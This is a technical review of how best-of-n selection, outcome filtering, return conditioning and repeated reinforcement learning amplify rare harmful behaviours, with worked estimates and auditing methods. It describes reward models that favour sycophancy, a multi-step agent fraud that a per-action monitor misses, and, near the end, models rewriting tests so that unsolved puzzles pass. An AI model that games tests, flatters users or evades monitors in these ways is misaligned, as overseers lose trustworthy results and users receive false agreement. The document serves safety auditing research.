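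The overall win rate is also a poor guide to the learned reward, because raters can choose sycophantic answers more often than not while the reward penalises them on average. Suppose that 90% of sycophantic answers win 60% of their comparisons, and the other 10% are so blatant that they win only 2%. Sycophantic answers then win 54% of the time overall, but their average reward is slightly lower than that of the alternatives, because a lopsided loss counts for more in log-odds than a narrow win.

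Raters may favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that raters were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers.

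Checking whether raters agree may not reveal the problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that shared working conditions can bias many raters in the same direction, so that they agree but are wrong. A model's judgments can carry the same bias as human preferences, although Shapira and colleagues see their result as support for replacing those preferences with explicit rules or judgments by other models. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma model compared answers under the guidance of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

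### The sycophancy experiments

Shapira and colleagues measured how often the reward favours sycophancy, using SycophancyEval, a set of factual questions with a user's opinion added. The questions came mainly from TriviaQA (1,000 prompts for each wording) and TruthfulQA (817). In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted being unsure, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?"

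For each prompt they generated 128 answers, telling the model to support the user in 64 and to correct the user in the other 64. Three public reward models trained on human preferences scored the answers: DeBERTa-v3 (about 0.4 billion parameters), an OpenLLaMA model (3 billion) and Beaver (7 billion). The sycophantic answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar across the reward models and question sets, and slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" challenges.

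They then tested whether this gap predicts how selection changes sycophancy. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-n to a different model, an instruction-tuned Llama 3, without telling it to agree or disagree. Sycophancy rose with n on the prompts where the reward favoured it and fell on the others. Across all prompts, the same model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning.

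The result supports using reward gaps to predict the direction of change, even when the answers used to measure the gap come from another model. It is weaker evidence about the size of the change, because the 64–64 split replaces the natural mix of answers. Style may also explain part of the gap, since answers from a model instructed to support the user could sound more confident. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, and all five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it opened with "I'm not entirely sure".

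Fein and colleagues also found sycophancy in current reward models, including the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2, so the problem is not limited to the older models that Shapira and colleagues used. Fein and colleagues reduced biases related to length and confidence by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal activations, but this method did not work for sycophancy.

### A competition between upper tails

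As n grows, the answer that best-of-n selects depends less on how typical harmful and safe answers score and more on which group produces the highest scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies this for mathematics and coding problems, where best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one.

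Going from one draw to two helps if a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. With very many draws, the outcome depends on the highest-scoring part of each group. If scores follow normal curves, the top-scoring answer will eventually come from the group with the wider spread, whatever the averages are. Two draws can help or hurt, and so can very many, which gives four patterns.

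| Higher average score | Wider spread | Accuracy as n grows | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Keeps rising | 18% |
| Incorrect | Correct | Falls, then rises | 1% |
| Correct | Incorrect | Rises, then falls | 71% |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | Keeps falling | 10% |

The shares follow from the averages and spreads that Yano and colleagues report for real reward scores. They used 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers each, and scored them with six leading open reward models. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Khalaf and colleagues had described the same four shapes in 2025. The contribution of Yano and colleagues is to derive them from the two groups' scores and to estimate where the third pattern turns:

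n* = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

For one reward model, RAMO, the scores of correct answers to school mathematics problems averaged −2.8 with a standard deviation of 0.7, and those of incorrect answers averaged −4 with a standard deviation of 1.18. From these figures, the formula gives a turning point of about 22 draws. For another reward model, on harder problems, the two standard deviations were so similar that the formula gives about e^102, more draws than anyone could make. The 71% of cases in the third pattern therefore include many in which accuracy never falls in practice.

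With the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, measured accuracy over all problems rose from 33% at n = 32 to 39% at n = 8,192, but on the problems where selection eventually backfired, it stayed near 16% up to n = 512 and then fell to 5%. Since this group contains only problems where accuracy fell, the size of the drop can't be used to estimate the effect on a typical problem.

In simulations with normally distributed scores, all four patterns appeared as predicted and the formula located the turning point well. But real scores often aren't normally distributed. For RAMO on one set of problems, a normal curve adequately fitted the scores of correct answers in 47% of cases, while a skewed curve with heavier tails did in 81%. The formula is therefore more useful for flagging possible amplification than for predicting it precisely.

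Suppose harmful answers are rare and their scores average −1 with a standard deviation of 2, while safe answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Best-of-2 then reduces harm to about 0.65 times its base rate, but best-of-16 raises it to about 1.5 times and best-of-100 to about 4.3 times. If harmful scores had the same spread as safe ones, best-of-100 would cut harm to about a twentieth of its base rate.

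Scores for harmful responses may vary widely because the reward model detects some harms and misses others. Suppose it gives low scores to 95% of lies but ranks the other 5% above every honest answer. Picking the highest-scoring of n responses then multiplies the rate of lying by about 0.05 × n while lies remain rare, which is 0.8 at n = 16 and 5 at n = 100.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this with a simulated robot arm. For each short movement, the robot's policy proposed up to 75 actions, and a physics simulator scored them for safety and progress. With an accurate simulator, going from 1 to 75 proposals cut the share of episodes with a safety violation from 10.3% to 4.5%. When the researchers added errors to the simulator, the share fell only to 9.1%.

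They also tried a rule that rejects every action the simulator predicts to be unsafe. With noise in the predicted positions of objects, the robot still chose an unsafe action in 95 decisions with 5 proposals and in 161 with 75. More proposals gave the rule more chances to find an action that scored well and was wrongly predicted to be safe.

### Estimating the factor from a labelled sample

An auditor can estimate the factor for a particular behaviour as follows:

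1. Draw outputs from the base policy, and score them with the same reward model that will do the selecting. Biases differ between reward models. Fein and colleagues found that an older one favoured long answers while several newer ones penalised them.
2. Label a sample for harm, and keep every harmful example. If luck affects the reward, label the risky act instead of the accident.
3. Find each harmful example's reward quantile among the outputs it will compete with. These are the rest of the dataset for a filter, and other answers to the same prompt for best-of-n, which relies on the order within a prompt, as *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) explains.
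4. Plot the quantiles as a histogram. A flat histogram means the reward is unrelated to the harm, and a peak at the right-hand edge is a warning.
5. For best-of-n, average n × U^(n−1) over the harmful examples. For a filter that keeps the top tenth, divide the share of harmful examples above the cut-off by 0.1. For a reward-tilted policy, divide the average of e^(βr) among harmful outputs by its average among all outputs.
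6. Multiply the factor by the base rate, and repeat for every n or β that the developer might use.

Estimating amplification under best-of-n requires precise quantiles near the top. If a harmful answer's true quantile is 0.99 and an auditor estimates it by comparing the answer with 1,000 others, sampling error alone typically produces an estimated amplification factor between 27 and 50 at n = 100. With 10,000 comparison answers, the range is about 33 to 41.

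Ties also need care because they can make the simple formula overstate amplification. If a fifth of all answers, including the harmful one, share the top score, U is 1 and the simple formula gives a factor of 100 at n = 100. The true factor is 5, because best-of-n chooses at random among the tied answers. Sessa and colleagues' exact formula for repeated answers handles this case if the auditor groups answers by score.

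The larger problem is usually the shortage of harmful examples. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, finding 30 of them takes about 300,000 outputs. An auditor can collect more by instructing or steering the model to misbehave, but these examples may differ in style from naturally occurring harm. If the number of examples collected per prompt doesn't reflect how often that prompt produces harm, the auditor also has to weight each prompt by its own base rate.

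If a filter keeps the top tenth of examples and 6 of 20 harmful ones rank there, the estimated amplification factor is 3. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a share measured on few cases, runs from about 15% to 52%, so the factor could be anywhere from 1.5 to 5.2. Khattar and colleagues also report Wilson intervals. In one of their tasks, violations rose from 4 in 10 episodes to 8 in 10 as the number of proposals grew from 5 to 50, but the 90% intervals, 19% to 65% and 54% to 93%, overlap.

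The factor for best-of-n is harder to estimate, because a few examples at the top determine almost the whole average. Suppose the reward is unrelated to the harm, so the true factor at n = 100 is 1. Ten harmful examples will all miss the top 3% of scores about 74% of the time, and in those cases the estimate averages only 0.05. The auditor would usually report that selection almost eliminates the harm when it actually has no effect. The common method of estimating error by resampling the same ten examples doesn't help, because it can't produce a high score that the sample lacks.

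A safer approach is to assume the worst about whatever the sample could have missed. If none of k harmful examples ranks above quantile u, the 3/N rule says that up to 3/k of harmful outputs could still do so, and each of those becomes at most n times as common. The limit on the factor is then

n × 3/k + (1 − 3/k) × n × u^(n−1)

For n = 100, with no harmful example above quantile 0.95:

| Harmful examples | Highest estimate the sample could give | Upper limit on the factor |
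|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 10.6 |
| 300 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 3,000 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

With 30 examples, the auditor can rule out the hundredfold worst case but can't tell whether selection reduces the harm or makes it ten times as common. With three or fewer examples, the formula doesn't lower the ceiling.

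## Why selecting on outcomes favours reckless people

The scores of harmful outputs give a usable estimate of amplification when the harm is visible in the output, as it is with a lie. The estimate fails when an act only sometimes causes harm, because the score then reflects what happened on one occasion instead of what was likely to happen. For example, a filter that keeps the fastest trips keeps those where the courier ran red lights safely and discards the crashes that show this driving is dangerous.

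Any gamble that usually succeeds can be overrepresented among the best results in this way. Its amplification factor depends on how often it succeeds and hardly at all on how bad its failures are.

### An invented example: keeping only the fast trips

Suppose a company has recordings of a million trips and wants to train a fast driving policy. The figures are invented, since measured rates of dangerous driving vary widely with the definition and the road. Drivers are reckless on 2% of trips. Of the reckless trips, 60% are fast, compared with 4% of the careful ones. One reckless trip in 500 ends in a crash, and no careful trip does. A crashed trip never counts as fast.

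| | Reckless | Careful | Reckless share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trips | 20,000 | 980,000 | 2% |
| Fast trips | 12,000 | 39,200 | 23.4% |
| Crashes in all trips | 40 | 0 | |
| Crashes in fast trips | 0 | 0 | |

Keeping only the fast trips makes recklessness 11.7 times as common. The filter keeps a fraction q = 5.12% of trips, so the largest possible increase is a factor of 1/q, or 19.5.

A model that imitates the fast trips will drive recklessly 23.4% of the time. If its reckless driving is as dangerous as people's, it will crash about once in 2,100 trips, while the drivers crashed once in 25,000. Yet none of the 51,200 trips it learned from contains a crash. By the 3/N rule, that many crash-free trips would normally put the crash rate below 1 in 17,000, about an eighth of the true figure. The rule fails here because the filter removed every crash, so the trips aren't a random sample.

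Increasing the penalty for crashing doesn't change which trips stay in the data, because the filter already discards every crashed trip. Comparing average scores instead favours careful driving if the penalty is large enough. If a fast trip earns 1 point, a slow one earns nothing and a crash loses 1,000 points, reckless trips average 0.6 − 1,000/500, or −1.4 points, and careful trips average 0.04. Reckless driving has the better average only if a crash loses less than 280 points.

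An auditor can estimate the new crash rate by combining two counts:

crash rate after selection = reckless share after selection × crashes per reckless trip before selection

The second count requires the failed trips, so a developer should store them even if no model will train on them.

### Policies that ask for a high return

Conditioning on a high return has the same weakness. In the gambling game of Paster and colleagues, one action always pays 1. A second pays 1 or −6 with equal probability, which averages −2.5. A third averages −5. The data come from a player who picks among the three at random. In the episodes that paid 1, the player took the safe action two thirds of the time and won with the second action the rest of the time. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 copies this mix, so it averages 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5), or about −0.17. In the experiment, the best average for a return-conditioned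 policy was −0.02, whereas always taking the safe action earns 1.

Conditioning did not make the second action more common in this game, because the safe action always reaches the target. The result is worse when only a gamble can reach it. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one action yields a reward of 100 with 1% probability and otherwise nothing, while another always yields 10. A policy conditioned on a reward of 100 always takes the gamble, although its average reward is only 1.

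Paster and colleagues found smaller failures in longer games. In one, Connect Four, the opponent sometimes failed to block the rightmost column. Half of the data came from a player who stacked pieces there in the hope that the opponent would not block. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, return conditioning averaged 0.8 using a transformer but only 0.24 using a simpler network. In a short version of the sliding puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, return conditioning won 57% of games. Increasing the data twentyfold, to 5 million steps, made no difference.

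In *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) built a simulated driving test similar to the invented example. One car follows another, which brakes hard at the last moment half the time and otherwise speeds away. The car behind earns points for distance and loses 100 if it crashes. The training data came from controllers that ranged from cautious to aggressive, and some of the aggressive ones crashed.

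| Policy | Average return | Trips without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 58.0 | 100% |
| Conditioned on the highest return in the data | 28.5 | 50% |
| Conditioned on the best controller's average return | 68.9 | 100% |
| Conditioned on a return tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100% |
| Planning for the worst case | 78.5 | 100% |

The policy given the highest target return crashed every time the lead car braked. A lower target avoided this, but Villaflor and colleagues found the best target arbitrary and expect it to be hard to choose without testing the policy. Their own method, in the last row, learns separate models of the driver and the traffic, then picks the plan whose worst predicted outcome is best.

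Their results in CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator, were milder. On one set of routes, plain imitation succeeded 95% of the time and conditioning on the highest return 92%, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs. On another set, conditioning on the highest return led to fewer collisions than plain imitation, 1.7 per kilometre against 4.6. The data for those routes came from a single autopilot, so it may have contained few gambles that conditioning on high return could favour.

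A model can also learn to gamble from demonstrations by people who avoid gambling. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) tested this in *DERAIL* with a task called RiskyPath. A safe route reaches a goal worth 1 in two steps, while a shortcut is equally likely to reach the goal in one step or to end somewhere worth −100. They ran several algorithms on demonstrations from an optimal expert, who takes the safe route. Some of these algorithms use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations and trains a policy to maximise it.

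An older algorithm of this type, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, did badly. It assumes that the probability of a whole sequence grows exponentially with its total reward, as if the expert could choose both whether to take the shortcut and where it leads. Since a lucky shortcut reaches the goal sooner, the algorithm can wrongly infer that the reward favours the shortcut. A later version, maximum causal entropy, treats only the actions as choices and did well. The other algorithms avoided the problem because they use individual actions instead of whole sequences.

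### Conditioning on average outcomes

Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, labels each recording with the average return of similar behaviour instead of its own return. It has three steps:

1. Sort the recordings into clusters that reveal how the person acted but not how lucky the person was.
2. Calculate the average return in each cluster.
3. Train the policy on every recording, with its cluster's average as the label. In use, ask for a high average.

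The first step uses two networks. One assigns the clusters, and the other predicts what the environment will do next, given the cluster. Training penalises the first network whenever its clusters make that prediction easier. If crashed trips had their own cluster, knowing the cluster would make the crash predictable, so the first network has to group them with other reckless trips. In the invented example, the ideal clusters would be reckless trips, labelled −1.4, and careful trips, labelled 0.04. A policy given 0.04 as its target would drive carefully.

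ESPER earned the maximum of 1 in the gambling game, averaged 0.99 in Connect Four and won 81% of games of 2048. Paster and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data, a policy reliably achieves the result it is conditioned on if and only if the label carries no information about random events in the environment.

The clustering needs a good model of the environment and is sensitive to training settings. Yang and colleagues add that ESPER doesn't account for luck in the reward, and that it gives the same label to very different behaviours that have the same average return, so the policy may blend them. Their method replaces the return with a learned summary of what happens later in the episode. Training penalises the summary for carrying any information about luck in the rewards or in the environment's next state.

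Averages are also accurate only if the data contain enough failures. A dataset with 100 reckless trips has an 82% chance of containing no crash. Without a crash, the average for reckless driving would be about 0.6 instead of −1.4, and any method based on averages would select it. For rare accidents, a developer may have to estimate the risk from data outside the dataset, such as insurance records.

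### What success conditioning guarantees

Russo replies to this criticism that the failures come from a mismatch between the success criterion and the real goal. When the two match, conditioning on success is a cautious way to improve a policy, and Russo's guarantee that it never lowers the success rate holds even if luck plays a part. Russo also proves an exact relation, which for a single decision is

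relative rise in the success rate = average ratio of new to old probability − 1

The average is over the new policy's actions. The right-hand side is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies. An auditor can calculate it from the policies without new trials, and if it is close to zero, the conditioning has achieved almost nothing. The method usually fails in this way, by changing the policy too little. In Russo's example of two actions that succeed almost equally often, one round of conditioning closes only 1% of the gap to the best policy.

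The guarantee holds even in Paster and colleagues' gambling game. If success means being paid exactly 1, the random player succeeds half the time and the conditioned policy succeeds 83% of the time, a relative rise of two thirds. Conditioning doubles the probability of the safe action and leaves that of the second action unchanged. Averaged over the conditioned policy's actions, the ratio of new to old probability is therefore 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1, or 5/3, as the formula requires. The average payout also rises, from about −2.17 to −0.17. Paster and colleagues object that the policy still loses money on average when it could earn 1 every time.

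In the driving example, success meant a fast trip, and the share of fast trips rose from 5.1% to 17%. Russo's theorem guarantees that increase but does not cover crashes, which became 11.7 times as common. To match the real goal, Russo would rescale each trip's value to lie between 0 and 1 and use it as the probability of labelling the trip a success. If a crash scores −1,000 points, its rescaled value is 0, a slow trip's is 0.999 and a fast trip's is 1. Careful trips then succeed 99.90% of the time and reckless ones 99.76%, so conditioning on success changes very little.

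Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can do better here because it maximises average reward, which takes crashes into account. It multiplies the odds of recklessness by e^(β × (−1.4 − 0.04)), which is about 0.24 when β is 1.

| Selection method | Reckless share, from 2% | Crash rate, from 1 in 25,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only fast trips | 23.4% | 1 in 2,100 |
| Condition on success, with crashes counted | 1.997% | 1 in 25,000 |
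| Reinforcement learning, with crashes counted | 0.48% | 1 in 104,000 |

The last row assumes that training includes enough crashes to estimate how much they lower the average reward. If none occur during training, reinforcement learning will favour reckless driving too.

Developers often define success as a return above some threshold, and raising that threshold can make the selection favour gambling instead of skill. Russo illustrates this with 100 options. One reliably pays about 0.9, and the other 99 average 0.5 but often pay close to 0 or 1. With a threshold of 0.8, the reliable option passes 92% of the time and a typical volatile one about 30%, so conditioning on success strongly favours the reliable option. With a threshold of 0.99, the reliable option passes 1.5% of the time and a typical volatile one 6.4%, so conditioning favours the volatile options.

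Russo's guarantee therefore applies to exact conditioning on a yes-or-no criterion that matches the goal. Paster and colleagues' criticism applies to policies conditioned on a particular return, especially a very high one, when the goal is a good average. Russo notes that for language models, the environment adds no luck while the model writes, because each token it chooses is appended to the text. Luck still affects the outcome when success depends on something the model didn't know, such as whether a guess is right or whether a customer will check a false claim.

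### Tests on recorded behaviour

The closest recent test on human data comes from robotics. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) start with demonstrations that all succeeded, so a filter on outcomes would remove none of them. Some still use unreliable techniques, such as picking up a marker by the edge of its cap. The researchers train a first policy on all the demonstrations, let it attempt the task, and train a classifier to distinguish its successes from its failures. They then discard the demonstrations that resemble the failures.

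On four tasks with a real two-armed robot, this raised the success rate by 15 to 40 percentage points. In a simulated task that mixed human and scripted demonstrations, it raised the success rate from 80% to 94%, compared with 87% for conditioning on success. The method scores a technique by how often it works for the robot, so it also catches techniques that work reliably only for humans. But it needs failures to be common. It used about 100 attempts on some tasks, and at a rate of 1 crash in 25,000 trips, 100 trips would have a 0.4% chance of including a crash.

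The share of an AI agent's successful runs that break rules depends heavily on how success is checked. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), 71 of 570 successful runs on AgentDojo, a set of tool-use tasks, broke a rule the agent was supposed to follow. On a set of airline customer-service tasks, 1 of 152 successful runs did so in one batch and 10 of 189 in another. The airline check compares the final database with the expected one, so a run that makes a forbidden change usually fails. A run that breaks a rule without affecting the final database would still pass.

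Some developers therefore also score how the agent worked. *ClawTrack* (2026) keeps a run for training only if the answer is correct and a grader gives the steps an average score of at least 0.65. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) compares filtering by behaviour with filtering by outcome for an agent that learns to fine-tune other models. Filtering by behaviour alone gave a higher overall score than filtering by outcome alone (30.7 compared with 26.1), but it improved results in 7 of 12 settings, compared with 8 for the outcome filter.

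Nobody seems to have measured how much selecting on outcomes amplifies rare, dangerous acts in records of human behaviour. Medical records would be a good place to test this, because patients can recover despite reckless treatment. *ClinSDT* (2026) also describes how return-conditioned models are already applied to sepsis care. Doctors would need to label risky treatments without knowing how the patients fared.

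## How repeated selection multiplies the effect

The estimates so far cover a single round of selection. Developers often select repeatedly, either by retraining a model on its own best outputs and selecting again, or by selecting at each step of a long task. The amplification from each round multiplies that of the earlier rounds, so a few rounds of mild selection can amplify a behaviour as much as one round of extreme selection.

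### Retraining a model on its own best outputs

Suppose a developer draws 32 answers to each prompt, keeps the best one, and trains a new model to give such answers in a single draw. If the new model copies them exactly, each of its answers is equivalent to the best of 32 from the original model. Repeating the process with the new model gives the equivalent of the best of 32 × 32, or 1,024, answers from the original. Sessa and colleagues state that, in general, k rounds of best-of-n equal one round of best-of-n^k. This rule requires exact copying and a reward that ranks answers the same way in every round.

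The ceiling for a single round therefore still applies, with n^k in place of n. For a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and n = 32:

| Rounds | Equivalent single round | Harmful share if harm outscores everything else | Harmful share if all harm sits at reward quantile 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best-of-32 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 2 | Best-of-1,024 | 9.7% | 3.7% |
| 3 | Best-of-32,768 | 96% | about 0 |

In the last column, two rounds make the harm 368 times as common, but the third almost eliminates it because about 33 of 32,768 draws score higher than the harmful outputs. After three rounds, the result depends on roughly the top 1 in 30,000 outputs. Few samples of scores are large enough to include outputs that rare, so an auditor has to measure the new model after each round instead of extrapolating from the first.

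Sessa and colleagues repeat the selection deliberately. Their method can use an n of only 2, so each round takes little compute and training is more stable, and developers can run as many rounds as they want. Ten rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to one round of best-of-1,024, so readers can't tell how strong the selection was from n alone. They also need the number of rounds.

Selection can also repeat without anyone planning it. The image generator Midjourney shows four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. A public dataset, JourneyDB, collects the enlarged pictures, and later models can train on them. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse this loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They assume a user who sees K outputs picks each one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward.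 One round of selection then multiplies the probability of any output by less than K.

If each request produces four pictures and harmful pictures score two points above all the others, each round of selection multiplies rare harm by 4e²/(e² + 3), or about 2.8. Harm that starts at 1 in 10,000 would make up most of the output after nine rounds. If the number of pictures per request, K, is very large, t rounds are equivalent to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty coefficient of 1/t, so each further round weakens the penalty. With rewards that span two points, harm that starts at 1 in 10,000 can make up at most 0.074% of the output after one round and 69% after five.

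Ferbach and colleagues prove that a model trained only on its own selected outputs eventually produces only the highest-scoring outputs the base policy could produce. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends the analysis to users with different tastes.

Ferbach and colleagues also ran the loop on a small image generator that had learned ten classes of picture, such as planes. In each of ten rounds, the model made 50,000 images and they kept 2,500 to train the next version. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed a plane, the model collapsed to making planes. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in whatever class it saw, which wasn't meant to favour any class. The shares of the ten classes still became more unequal each round, because the classifier was more confident about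 some classes than others. A harmful behaviour with a slight, accidental scoring advantage could spread in the same way.

### Selecting at every step of a task

Suppose a policy makes ten decisions in a row, each time picking at random from the top tenth of the base policy's actions. Each choice can make an action ten times as likely, so a particular sequence of ten actions can become 10^10 times as likely. If the policy instead picked at random from the top tenth of complete sequences, a sequence could become at most ten times as likely.

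The difference matters only for harm that takes several unusual steps. The table shows the worst case for three harms with about the same base rate.

| How the harm happens | Base rate | Top tenth of whole sequences | Top tenth at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful act, possible at any step | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two acts, each with a chance of 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
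| Four acts, each with a chance of 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Every time |

The last row might describe a fraud in which a customer-service agent opens an account without being asked, changes the address, issues a refund and deletes the note about it. If people do each of these things a tenth of the time, a monitor that checks one action at a time will find nothing rare. The effect can also multiply across the movements of the simulated robot arm, which chose among up to 75 proposals for each one. A harm that takes two unusual movements could become up to 75², or 5,625, times as common.

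Selecting the top tenth of whole sequences restores the limit of 10, but it gives up much of the reward, since few of those sequences are excellent at every step. Another option is to spread the limit across the steps. Over ten steps, each step can then multiply probabilities by at most 10^0.1, or about 1.26, so the policy can discard only the worst 21% of actions each time.

A third option is to limit how much more often the policy reaches any given situation than the base policy does. If no situation can become more than ten times as common, neither can a harm that is visible in the situation itself, however many steps led there. Calculating the best policy under this limit is practical for a small problem with known probabilities, but a robot or a language model meets far too many situations to list.

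Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study a related problem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, where the reward is wrong in a few "corrupt" states. In one of their examples, a household robot short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower, and so receives the maximum reward. If an agent can stay in any state it likes, they propose that it pick at random among all the states whose reward exceeds a threshold. When at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and high rewards are plentiful, this agent loses at most about 6% of the maximum reward on average.

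Most tasks require moving between states. Everitt and colleagues warn against simply picking at random among high-reward policies, because these may all be different routes to the same corrupt state. Their general method works as follows:

1. Estimate how much reward each policy gets from each state.
2. Find separate sets of states, each of which supplies enough reward to support one policy.
3. Pick a state at random from all the sets, and follow the policy that its set supports.

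A policy that gets reward from many states is therefore more likely to be picked, and its reward would be misleading only if many of those states were corrupt. The guarantee is weak for an agent that spends much of its time moving between rewarding states. The first step also requires trying an enormous number of policies, and Everitt and colleagues call the method unsuitable for practical use.

In a test of the simpler idea on a small grid, one square showed a reward of 1 but was actually worth nothing, and up to four others were worth 0.9. With four good squares, a standard learning algorithm spent almost all its time on the corrupt square and averaged a true reward of about 0.01, while agents that picked at random averaged 0.67 to 0.77. With only one good square, the agents that picked at random averaged 0.05 to 0.38, so the protection random picking gives depends on good options outnumbering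 corrupt ones.

These agents choose evenly among states instead of starting from human behaviour, so there is no limit on how much more often they do harm than people do. A quantilizer that ranks complete human sequences still does harm at most 1/q times as often as people do, even if every top-scoring sequence leads to the same corrupt state.

### How minority behaviours take over in reinforcement learning

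Reinforcement learning also repeats selection, because it updates the model many times, each time on outputs from the latest version. Conditioning on success illustrates how the effect can compound, since each round of exact conditioning multiplies the odds of one behaviour against another by the ratio of their success rates. If a behaviour always succeeds twice as often as the alternatives, its frequency rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.3% after seven rounds and 62% after fourteen.

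In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch, which let them know exactly what was in the data. The models learned from general mathematical text and up to three collections of worked problems, each with a recognisable style. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 use two different styles of computer code, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 use ordinary prose. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

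| Model size (parameters) | Worked problems in the data | Styles before reinforcement learning | Dominant style afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | TinyGSM and four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | 28% TinyGSM, 62% OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM |
| 150 million | TinyGSM and eight passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | Similar to the row above | OpenMathInstruct1 |
| 150 million | All three collections | A mixture | TinyGSM |
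| 1 billion | All three collections | A mixture, with prose the rarest | Prose |

In the first row, the minority style took over within one pass through the training problems. It was also the more accurate style at the start, so this result fits the calculation for conditioning on success. The second and fourth rows contradict the calculation, because TinyGSM was more accurate at the start in both but another style took over. The model in the second row also ended up less accurate than the one in the first. Early success rates therefore can't reliably predict which behaviour will take over, and a test on a small model can give the wrong answer for a larger one.

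In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Both started with low scores, but training raised Qwen's to about 60% and Llama's to only about 30%. Before training, Qwen checked its work and abandoned failing approaches more often than Llama did.

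After Llama learned four such habits from examples, reinforcement learning strengthened two of them (checking and backtracking) and weakened the other two (setting subgoals and working backwards from the target). But each of the weakened habits survived when the examples paired it only with backtracking, so whether a behaviour survives depends on which others compete with it.

Gandhi and colleagues also traced the habits to pretraining data. They used a language model to count the habits in 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages, OpenWebMath and FineMath. They then gave Llama further pretraining on OpenWebMath text filtered to contain more of them. After the same reinforcement learning, this Llama improved as much as Qwen had. Filtering pretraining text can therefore change what reinforcement learning later amplifies.

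An average over all tasks can completely hide such a change. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small Qwen model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working either forwards or backwards through the steps, with equal shares of each method. Each method suited one of two types of puzzle, but the model at first chose between them at random and solved about 80% of short puzzles. After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, it matched the method to the puzzle and solved at least 95%.

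Half of the puzzles suited each method, so the overall share of forward reasoning stayed at 50%, even though its share on the puzzles that suited it had roughly doubled. When 75% or 90% of the training puzzles suited forward reasoning, its overall share rose to match. A harmful shortcut that earns high reward on one type of task could likewise become more common on that type without changing the overall rate, so an auditor should compare rates separately for each type.

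Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies emerge, and models that knew only one method levelled off at 50% to 60%. All three studies examined styles and strategies rather than harmful behaviour. Where the starting share is known, the behaviour began at 28% or more, so it could become at most 3.6 times as common. The experiments show that a minority behaviour can become dominant, but they don't show that this will happen to a behaviour that starts at 1 in 10,000.

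### Reward hacking before and after training

Reward hacking, which means earning the reward through a flaw in the scoring without doing the task, is closer to the harms that concern an auditor. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built *Countdown-Code* to measure it exactly. The model receives one file with a Countdown puzzle and another with the test that checks the solution, and it can edit both. The model has hacked the reward if the test passes but the original puzzle is still unsolved, for example because the model rewrote the test to accept anything.

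OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 16,000 demonstrations, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were hacks, which a filter on outcomes can't remove because they pass. Models trained on the demonstrations almost never hacked at first, so an auditor who tested them before reinforcement learning would have seen almost no sign of the problem. During reinforcement learning, the most susceptible models began hacking within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B ended with hack rates above 96%. That is about 80 times the share of hacks in the data, and a far larger multiple of the rate just before reinforcement learning.

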